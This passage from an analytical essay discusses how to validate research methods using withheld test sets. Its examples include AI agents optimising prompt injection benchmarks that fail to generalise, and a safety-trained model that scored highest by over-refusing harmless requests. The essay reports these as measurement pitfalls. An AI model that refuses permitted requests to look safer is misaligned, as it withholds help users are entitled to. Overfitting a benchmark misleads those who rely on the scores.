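The TabPFN question partly meets the first condition. Researchers could withhold real datasets on which a model's accuracy is known to have fallen, add others with harmless changes, and count how often the alarm is right. That would show how well the alarm works without relying on Nguyen's opinion of the agent's data. But the question also required a theoretical justification and a reason why the method suits this kind of model, and this test would provide neither. The Personas question is even harder to test, since researchers would first have to agree on what makes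 a set of traits useful.

A method can also pass a single withheld test even if it works only in some situations. In a separate experiment, agents optimised just one prompt injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the withheld one. But on two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed only 2.0% on the other. The main study avoided this problem by requiring progress on several benchmarks.

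A test must also measure a method's harmful side effects. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to train it to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a larger run that combined scores for ten kinds of harm, the highest-scoring model got 48.0 points, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected the higher-scoring model because it refused too many harmless requests, which they knew only because they had measured refusals separately.

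Their check on general ability was less sensitive and could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. As they say, the check rules out a collapse, but a user might well notice a loss of 10 points.

Every benchmark is itself a dataset that somebody built, with its own labels, exclusions and definitions. Before accepting one, Chen, Wen and Kirchner inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 examples would contain no wrong labels 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). More careful inspection would be worth the effort because, for most behaviours, the same few benchmarks were used to judge well over a hundred methods.

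In the payroll study, next year's payroll records could serve as a withheld test, but they would also leave out the unemployed, so an estimate that excluded the unemployed could pass.
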